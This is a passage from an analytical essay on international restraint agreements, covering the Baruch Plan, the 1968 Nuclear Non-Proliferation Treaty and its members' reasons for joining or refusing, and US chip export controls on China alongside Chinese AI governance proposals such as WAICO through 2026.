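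The offer also came late. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set out the problem clearly in April 1945, but officials were busy with the war and the future of Europe, and serious planning began only after Hiroshima. By the time Baruch spoke, Stalin's atomic programme was ten months old, and a spy scandal and quarrels over Iran and Turkey had reduced American interest in a deal.

In 1944, two years before the Baruch Plan, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it and to begin talks on control. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". An announcement might have taught Stalin something about his allies, even if it told him little about the bomb because Soviet spies were already at work on the project. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough to bring about an agreement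 on control.

A fairer order of steps would have reduced what Stalin stood to lose if the Americans walked out, but it would not have given him a reason to stop building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not appear to fear either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and that he thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country.

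Stalin might have agreed to a deal that offered him enough in return, but American officials had trouble thinking in those terms. Stimson at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its political system in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped this demand and suggested that the Soviets give up atomic development in return for peaceful technology and a promise not to use the bomb. That was more generous, but it would have left the United States as the only country that had ever built one.

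Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." This is the best direct testimony that the decision was already fixed, although an old diplomat's memory is weaker evidence than a cable from 1946. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that was Stalin's reason, he may have been closer to a trust dilemma, and might have behaved differently towards an American president he believed. This is less likely because he evidently did not fear an arms race.

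Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required much more drastic changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or roughly equal American and Soviet forces. The evidence seems to support this, though they admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

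They wrote their study partly for people thinking about how to govern AI, but they note two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. By 1946 the world had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the dangers of AI are more theoretical. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances stop mattering much. Whoever leads in AI might therefore find it even harder to give up that lead than Truman's government did.

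Washington could have tested Stalin without disarming, by halting bomb production for a year of talks. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947, so the pause would have left it with about six fewer. It would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it would have answered *Pravda*'s question and made the American offer harder for Stalin to refuse.

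## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The Baruch Plan would have taken atomic weapons away from every country, and it failed. Twenty-two years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a treaty that let them keep their bombs while nearly every other country promised not to acquire any. The treaty now has about 190 members. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and only North Korea has withdrawn.

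Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA is the United Nations disarmament office), a nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the three sponsors, France and China. The duties of these five differ from everyone else's:

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
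| Nuclear weapons | May keep them but not pass them on | May not make or receive them |
| Inspection of civil nuclear sites | Not required | Required |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Changes to the treaty | Each can block any change | Only those on the inspection agency's board can |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

In his *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the negotiators that history would see the treaty as "a landmark in the effort of mankind to avoid nuclear disaster". A government without the bomb could agree with him about the danger and still notice that the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

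### What the other members received

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. These terms gave governments a real reason to join in the 1960s, when many expected reactors to power their economies. They also worked against the treaty's purpose, because some of the technology that makes reactor fuel can make material for bombs.

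Article V, which now looks odd, deals with peaceful nuclear explosions. Some engineers at the time hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours, but the treaty bans the devices for most members because they are also bombs. Johnson promised that the ban would impose no "technological penalty", since the United States would carry out peaceful explosions for others. Little came of the idea, but the promise shows how far the sponsors went to answer the complaint that members would fall behind in civil technology.

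Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It specifies no deadline, number of weapons or penalty. Scheinman (2021) writes that the relationship between this promise and the ban on new nuclear states was still unsettled after fifty years. Some members take slow disarmament as a sign of bad faith, while others blame it on poor relations between the major powers. Because the wording is vague, both sides can claim the text supports them.

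Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In the acceptance rule from the arms-race models, this lowers $K$, the harm a country suffers if a rival cheats, because the country does not have to stay bound while its rival arms. But three months is far too short to build a bomb from nothing, so the exit was worth more to a country with an advanced civil programme, such as West Germany, than to one without a reactor.

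The treaty also began with a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. This gave countries without the bomb some leverage over the nuclear states' promise to disarm. In April 1995 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution offering them assurances against nuclear threats, and in May they gave up that leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. The extension created the commitment problem that the follower faced in the invented freeze, since the nuclear states no longer needed the others' consent to keep the treaty in force.

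For America's allies, the most valuable compensation for giving up the bomb was American protection, which was not part of the treaty. It meant they would not have to face the Soviet Union alone. Countries without such an ally got much less. In June 1968 the Security Council adopted a resolution welcoming promises of help for treaty members that suffered a nuclear attack, but five of its fifteen members abstained, including India. If the attacker held a veto, it could also block any help through the Council.

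### West Germany and the inspectors

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not produce nuclear weapons. According to History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*, President Kennedy once privately threatened to consider "hauling out" American forces from Western Europe if West Germany broke that promise. Under the new treaty, West Germany would make the promise to the Soviet Union as well, which could then complain about German compliance.

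The treaty would also bring in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. By the end of 1965, according to an American assessment held by the National Security Archive, West Germany had spent about $1 billion on nuclear energy. It was spending another $200 million to $250 million a year and hoped to become a leading world supplier of reactors. Its main competitors included American firms, which the treaty did not subject to inspection.

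A secret American intelligence paper in the Wilson Center's archive describes two West German fears. Inspectors from communist countries might steal industrial secrets, and the Soviet Union might cripple West German research by making accusations about the civil nuclear programme. These resemble the fears that Coe and Vaynman found behind failed arms-control deals, except that here the secrets were largely commercial. A chronology in the National Security Archive shows that Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, discussed industrial espionage and nuclear blackmail with the American secretaries of state and defence in Washington in February 1967.

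The Americans answered partly through the wording of the inspection article. Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, already inspected its members' plants, and those members preferred its inspectors to the IAEA's. State Department records from August 1967 show American delegates working on the text with their Soviet counterparts, while maintaining that Euratom's inspections must continue and that a transition period was essential. Article III therefore lets countries act as a group in making inspection agreements with the IAEA, and gives them time to negotiate.

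The other answer was to accept inspection at home. On 2 December 1967 Johnson announced that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves" (safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounts). He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the agency except those with direct national security significance. N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* reported that the offer covered private as well as government activities. Britain made a similar offer within days.

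The idea was several years old. In an interview, Fisher (1968), the deputy head of the American arms control agency, recalled a programme under which the major nuclear powers would accept "the same inspection they recommend for other states" at a growing number of their peaceful sites.

Johnson's offer to open American power stations to inspection addressed other countries' concern about commercial competition. If inspections slowed a German reactor builder or exposed its designs, its American competitor would now run the same risk. President Carter later told the Senate that Johnson had wanted to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Carter also called the offer evidence that the treaty "does not discriminate". That was too strong. American companies would share the burden of inspection, but the treaty still allowed the American government to keep its weapons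 and make more, and inspecting power stations would do nothing to stop it.

Inspections were less equal in practice than in the speech. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, describes the announcement as a "pitch" to countries without the bomb, which would face intrusive surveillance while the nuclear states would not. The IAEA has had little reason to spend its limited budget looking for secret bomb-making in countries that make bombs openly, and it has inspected only a small share of the sites those countries offered.

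The argument in Bonn continued after Johnson's offer. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a coalition too divided to decide whether to join, especially after Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring in August 1968. Conservatives feared that signing would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow. But the American ambassador, George McGhee, said West Germany was "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the American weapons on its soil (National Security Archive).

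In April 1969, Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the secretary of state in *FRG - Further Delay on NPT Signature* that some German politicians were using the familiar objections to justify opposition really based on "nationalistic emotions" and political advantage (Hughes 1969). He was writing privately, so he probably meant it. But he worked for a government that wanted West Germany to sign, and a German politician could have been trying to win votes and worried about Soviet inspectors at the same time.

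Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty. Brandt replaced him in October 1969, and West Germany signed the next month. It ratified the treaty only in 1975, after Euratom and the IAEA agreed on how to divide the inspections. As with the two Katōs in Japan, one leader accepted terms that another from the same government could not. Brandt had raised the fear of espionage himself, so he had evidently not overlooked it.

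### Why China joined and India did not

China denounced the treaty in 1968 as a plot by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly. It had tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it could have joined as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal, and it must have objected to something other than losing its own weapons. China was then on bad terms with both the United States and the Soviet Union, and Chinese officials had argued that more nuclear countries would weaken the superpowers' hold on the world. The government in Taiwan, which still held China's seat at the United Nations, signed the treaty in China's name.

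When China joined in March 1992, the treaty's terms were the same as in 1968, but China's circumstances had changed. It had held the UN seat since 1971, had belonged to the IAEA since 1984, and was buying foreign reactors. The Soviet Union no longer existed, so there was no superpower partnership left to resist. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty. China was also trying to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

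The Chinese records that could show which of these reasons mattered most remain largely closed. Chinese leaders could have acted on any of them without changing their view of how dangerous nuclear weapons were. A country that has the bomb benefits when its neighbours don't have it, and by 1992 China had more to lose from a Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese bomb than to gain from embarrassing the superpowers. China had come to value a limit it once called a monopoly, partly because the limit protected its own position.

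India called the system "nuclear apartheid", objecting that the treaty gave permanent privileges to the countries that had tested first. It did not dispute that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had proposed a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954, and Indian officials maintained that the five recognized nuclear powers should give up their bombs as well.

The cut-off date was especially bad for India because it counted China, the rival that mattered most to India, among the states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later. A Western European government could accept having fewer rights than the United States because the United States protected it, but India would have been accepting fewer rights than a recent enemy, without an ally's weapons on its soil.

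India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but could not join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, because that status was reserved for countries that had tested before 1967. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict its sale. India tested again in May 1998, and its officials cited the treaty's permanent extension among their reasons. The Security Council, including China, unanimously condemned those tests and Pakistan's tests the same month.

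A skeptic could say that India demanded universal disarmament as an excuse to keep its options open, and the public record can't rule that out. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states never tested the demand by offering a schedule for cutting their own arsenals in return for India's membership. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, which gave India access to much of the civil nuclear trade without requiring it to sign the treaty.

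### Collusion and consent

Later research gives some support to China's account of how the treaty came about. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) begins with two familiar explanations. One is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb because they were better off if everyone did.

One explanation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats it as a bargain. In one description of that bargain, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), the nuclear states promise to move credibly towards disarmament. The other explanation treats the treaty as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other.

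An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose thirty countries are considering the bomb, stopping the spread would bring the superpowers a benefit of 20, and coercing one determined country would impose a burden of 4 on them. Coercing all thirty would impose a burden of 120, so they would not try. If 27 will hold back voluntarily, coercing the other three imposes a burden of only 12. But many of the 27 will hold back only if they expect someone to stop the other three, since one of those may be a neighbour.

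The superpowers also had to act together. The United States would have strained its alliances for nothing if it had denied the bomb to its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own. Coe and Vaynman think both governments had learned how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be, the United States from France and the Soviet Union from China. They support their theory with documents from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. If the theory is right, the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

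The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that trouble with France and China brought the superpowers together. He argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about Germany, and that the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States made both sides want a stable Europe. The documents support him on Germany's importance. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question Part 1* describes a West German bomb as a key concern in both East and West. The National Security Archive (2019) judges that finding West Germany a nuclear role within NATO was essential to the breakthrough of 1966–67. On either account, the superpowers cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and many of those countries had their own reasons to want that limit.

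Enforcement was uneven. Research that Maddux summarises found that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, then pressed them to keep their programmes hidden and untested. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". A country deciding whether to trust the treaty could see that the punishment a rival faced for building a bomb might depend on how useful that rival was to Washington.

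### Whether the treaty restrained its members

More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bressler (2021) reports that no country has successfully produced them while under the treaty and its inspections. But countries chose whether to join, so this record may partly reflect which countries were willing to forgo nuclear weapons anyway.

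In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 90 each have a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, and the other 10 each have a 7 per cent chance. If only the 90 join the treaty, non-members will be seven times as likely as members to start one, even if the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews the attempts to deal with this problem. Of thirteen quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Weapons programmes are few and secret, so changing the start date of one or two can change a study's conclusion.

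Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried a more careful comparison in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that looked similar and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in any year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

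CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, though not proof. Two countries can look alike in the data while one leader privately wants a bomb and refuses to sign for that reason. If those countries were matched, a difference that existed beforehand would look like an effect of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Smaller ones could still make the treaty's effect look stronger than it is.

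The treaty may have had its clearest effect on countries that joined under one government and later had another that wanted the bomb. To build one, the new government would have to expel or deceive the inspectors, and either could bring sanctions or an attack. Researchers can't easily identify these countries with statistics, because their governments have strong reasons to claim they never wanted a weapon.

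Kaplow (2013) studied violations instead of membership and found strong support for the idea that countries' compliance depends on the regime's track record. A member that sees others break the rules has less reason to expect restraint from its neighbours, so one violation can weaken compliance well beyond the country responsible.

### Danger, compensation and pressure

Many governments shared a view of the danger, but they often feared their neighbours' bombs more than nuclear weapons in general. A country with no weapons programme gave up little by joining and gained inspections of a possible rival. Such countries already knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do, and most were never going to compete with the superpowers. For them the treaty could be a safeguard even if it also preserved the advantage of the five recognised nuclear powers.

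Compensation mattered more for countries that could have built a bomb. West Germany got a say in NATO's nuclear planning, inspection by Euratom and a promise that American companies would face the same inspectors. It also relied on American troops for protection, and Washington could threaten to withdraw them, so nobody can neatly separate what West Germany accepted willingly from what it accepted because it had to.

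Another possible explanation is that many countries that signed the treaty stayed without bombs mainly because nobody would sell them the means to make them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can obtain the materials for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel, and that a cartel is harder to maintain when several great powers compete. Jan Ruzicka also lists coercive diplomacy and the use of force to block access to nuclear technology among the bargains underlying the regime.

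These explanations imply different futures for the treaty. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American pressure is weakening because the balance of power has become less favourable to the United States, its politics have polarised and it is losing legitimacy abroad. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warned that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China would give many countries a reason to build their own bombs. If members stayed in mainly because of American protection and pressure, the members to watch are rich allies with advanced civil nuclear industries, because they would lose the most if that protection weakened and could build a bomb soonest.

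## American chip controls and Chinese governance proposals, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, applying to AI the method nuclear exporters had used. Most countries facing the nuclear restrictions had signed a treaty that gave them something in return. China had signed no agreement on chips, and the United States offered it nothing.

### What the United States restricted

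On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced rules to limit China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips "used in military applications" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Berkeley Lab (2022), an American government laboratory, called the controls unprecedented. The rules covered some goods made abroad with American technology and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

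Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, gave the official reasons for the controls in a statement reported by DIGITIMES (2022). She said China was using these capabilities to watch its own citizens and "fuel its military modernization". The American government saw both as dangers posed by China, but neither is a danger to everyone, China included. The controls therefore began without a safeguard reading in the full sense, though others supplied one later.

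Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already given a broader reason on 16 September, when he dropped the older policy of staying a couple of chip generations ahead and said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Bureau itself linked the controls to this goal at a public briefing on 13 October, so Chinese officials didn't have to guess at the connection.

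The speech had four parts, and CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* lists investing in science and training engineers ahead of protecting technology. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, also started with investment when he explained the strategy at Brookings (2022) two weeks later. Beijing had little reason to object to American spending on science, but it did have reason to object to the controls, because they widened the American lead by slowing China down.

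They then changed almost every year:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that combine high computing power with fast links to other chips, and for tools to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New limits catch the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall under the first ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking tools |
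| January–May 2025 | Biden issues worldwide limits on AI chip sales, and Trump withdraws them before they take effect |
| April–August 2025 | Trump blocks Nvidia's weaker H20, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows case-by-case sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% |

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, described the first of these loopholes to the newsletter ChinaTalk early in 2025. Nvidia had slowed the links between its chips to satisfy the 2022 rule, but developers could train models in ways that needed less communication between chips. He also said that smuggling does not make the controls useless, because a Chinese company might get tens of thousands of chips that way, but a million would mean a trade worth tens of billions of dollars, which is much harder to hide.

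Chinese companies have found other ways to get computing power. American law covered the sale of a chip but not renting time on it from abroad, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. But the paper also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

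China's foreign ministry responded to the first controls by accusing the United States of abusing them to keep its technological hegemony. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. He was less direct in a July 2026 speech. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) describes the speech as open criticism of the American chip restrictions, which is a fair guess at his meaning but goes further than the words InfoCom reports.

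The sales that Trump allowed made the official reasons for the controls harder to believe. If an H200 would help the Chinese army, giving the American treasury a quarter of the sale price doesn't change that. The administration's defenders answered that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which is also an argument about staying ahead. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the weaker chips. According to InfoCom, Nvidia said in its annual report that by early 2026 it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market, and that its absence had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers.

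### Spending a lead on caution

Amodei gave ChinaTalk a reason for the controls that Kendler and Sullivan had not given. He argued that if the United States and China are level, neither will slow down, because the technology is too valuable to both. Opponents of any American proposal to regulate AI then object that China would overtake the United States, and Amodei thinks they are right. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and he prefers holding the rival back because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He guessed that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead, but said this might prove futile.

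In its 2026 paper, Anthropic called for an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months. It estimated, with some uncertainty, that American models were at least several months ahead. To widen the gap, it recommended tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It warned that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions, and claimed that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

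Armstrong's 2013 model gives the argument some support. When capabilities are visible and enmity is at its maximum, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent.

But the lead in that model is the gap between the best two teams, and the best two AI companies are probably both American. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the few companies at the frontier are all in the United States. Holding China two years back would not slow a race between them. Amodei answers that one law can bind all American companies, whereas nothing can bind two rival states in the same way. His argument therefore depends on both controls on China and a domestic law, and the United States could easily adopt the controls without the law.

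Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is that Anthropic expects new military uses of AI to reach the field within weeks, while his research found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI needs ten years or more to change the balance of power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to hurry. Amodei partly agrees. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thinks the years that matter will be over by 2030.

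Their disagreement seems to depend mainly on this. A reader commented under Ding's post that Ding hardly considers that AI could speed up its own development. The criticism is fair when it comes to how fast models will improve, but Ding is writing mostly about how fast armies and companies can reorganise around them, and rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't determine that.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead is safer and cites Armstrong and colleagues for support, but the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race and has little to do with the size of the lead. His warning that tighter controls would damage cooperation is more convincing. Some proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on chips to record how their owners use them. If China has moved to chips of its own design, American inspectors will know much less about what those chips can report. Ding accepts that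 the controls might be worth the harm to cooperation, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge that harm.

One can also argue the opposite of Anthropic's claim about talks. A larger lead gives the leader more to trade, including the chips it has been withholding, but it also means the follower loses more from any limit that holds each side where it is.

The motive behind the controls is hard to judge because a leader that wants time for caution and a leader that wants to dominate will both widen their lead first. Their conduct differs only later, when the cautious leader slows down, and by then the follower has already fallen behind. The Soviet Union faced a similar order of steps in 1946, when Baruch asked it to reveal its uranium before the United States gave up any bombs.

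A Chinese official could believe everything *2028* says about safety and still conclude that its purpose was to keep China behind. The paper supports safety talks, but it also calls for a lead so that democracies can obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. In its favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with companies giving up part of it to be more cautious. Anthropic would also profit from the policy, since it competes with the Chinese companies that the policy would slow.

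The values from the earlier worked example show when such an official would welcome the policy. Suppose the leader uses part of its lead to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, while the controls lower the follower's chance of coming first from 45 per cent to 20. The follower gains 5 from the lower risk and loses 12.5 from its reduced chance of coming first, so it is worse off even if the leader keeps its promise. If the follower thought catastrophe ten times as bad, the gain would be 50, and it would be better off if it saw more than a one-in-four chance of the leader keeping that promise. The argument can therefore work on a follower that is very afraid of catastrophe and moderately trusts the leader, but that doesn't describe Beijing's public position since 2022.

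### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, who had explained Sullivan's strategy at Brookings, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other. The two governments issued separate accounts:

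| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Global governance with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI |

The United States restricted China's access to chips because it feared what China would do with AI, and China came to the talks wanting to raise its objections to those restrictions. That would have made it hard for officials to discuss technical safety alone.

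Amodei told ChinaTalk he understood that the Chinese had shown little interest when Americans approached them about AI safety. He stressed that he had not been part of any delegation, and he didn't name Geneva. Even if he was right, what looked like a lack of interest in safety could have been a refusal to discuss it separately from chips, and an American negotiator might have had trouble telling the difference.

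The two governments announced no joint statement and no date for a second round. They cooperated more at the United Nations. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution limited what anyone could build. Reactive devaluation did not stop either government from backing its rival's draft when doing so required almost no concessions. In November Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding about nuclear weapons, and in December the United States tightened the chip controls again. A new official dialogue on AI did not come until the autumn of 2026.

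### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States closed the H800 loophole. His officials must have started drafting it before then, but they already had the earlier controls to respond to. The initiative calls for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice, and it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) identifies two of the initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and AI as a global public good, as the groundwork for what came next.

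In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the G7. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

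Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, train people, encourage open-source software, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. One of its purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of the functions Magliveras lists is a cap on the size of a training run, a pause, or an inspection of a company's models, so WAICO barely meets the definition of a restraint proposal.

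Under its voting rules, the other members could outvote China. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting, with two thirds of all members needed for a quorum. If 38 countries belonged, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes would then be enough. But most of the other members depend on Chinese technology or finance and would have little reason to try to outvote China.

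Magliveras worries more about a weak start. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two members would then make a quorum. China's foreign ministry announced on 9 November 2026 that China was the first to ratify, and by then the number of founding members had risen to 38 (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)). The Russian site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and Russia's decree of acceptance, so it may conflate the two events.

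WAICO's members have held a first meeting in Beijing, where an Iranian diplomat demanded affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries and warned against technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). This was predictable, since Iran is under heavy American sanctions, but it suggests that some members care about WAICO mainly as a way around other countries' restrictions.

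European analysts disagree about how seriously to take WAICO. One contributor to a discussion published by CEIAS, a research institute, thinks China built the organisation to make its alternative to rights-based AI governance look normal, but calls the effort more aspirational than effective so far. Another contributor, Veronika Blablová, suggests it may be wrong to think of WAICO as a body for setting norms. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

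### Why Washington refused

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan three days before Li proposed WAICO. In it, the administration complained that many international efforts on AI governance favoured burdensome rules or reflected Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

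China kept inviting the United States anyway. In November 2026 its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China hoped the Americans would join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying the South China Morning Post). Days later, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. At the same summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

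Trump's objection to international AI governance resembles Beijing's objection to the chip controls, except that the United States is ahead. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly warned that it could hold the United States back against China. Each government suspects that the other's rules would help the other side. Both have some basis for this, since the chip controls do slow China, and a general ban on technology barriers would end those controls.

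China's role as the proposer only partly explains the American refusal. Kratsios rejected control by any international body, and the administration has also turned against organisations unconnected to AI or to Chinese proposals. Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO* quotes the 2025 National Security Strategy, which opposes "sovereignty-sapping incursions" by intrusive transnational organisations. This administration would probably have refused WAICO even if it had been based in Geneva and led by a Canadian. An American government more comfortable with international bodies might have given more weight to the proposal's Chinese origin.

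Trump was also speaking to voters at home, for whom "globalist" has long been an insult. His speech alone can't show whether he thinks international rules would be dangerous for the United States or prefers not to be seen accepting any.

### What each proposal would have cost its proposer

| Proposal | What the proposer gives up | What it asks of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chip sales | Slower AI development |
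| Six months of caution from a two-year lead | A quarter of the lead | To stay 18 months behind |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Very little | An end to technology barriers |
| WAICO | Fees, training places and possibly some votes | To join a body without its closest allies |

The chip controls cost American chipmakers a lot of money. Nvidia alone took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when the Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China. These losses are not evidence that the US government was concerned about a shared danger, because a government that only wanted to dominate would have accepted them too. The controls also did not restrict what American AI developers could build.

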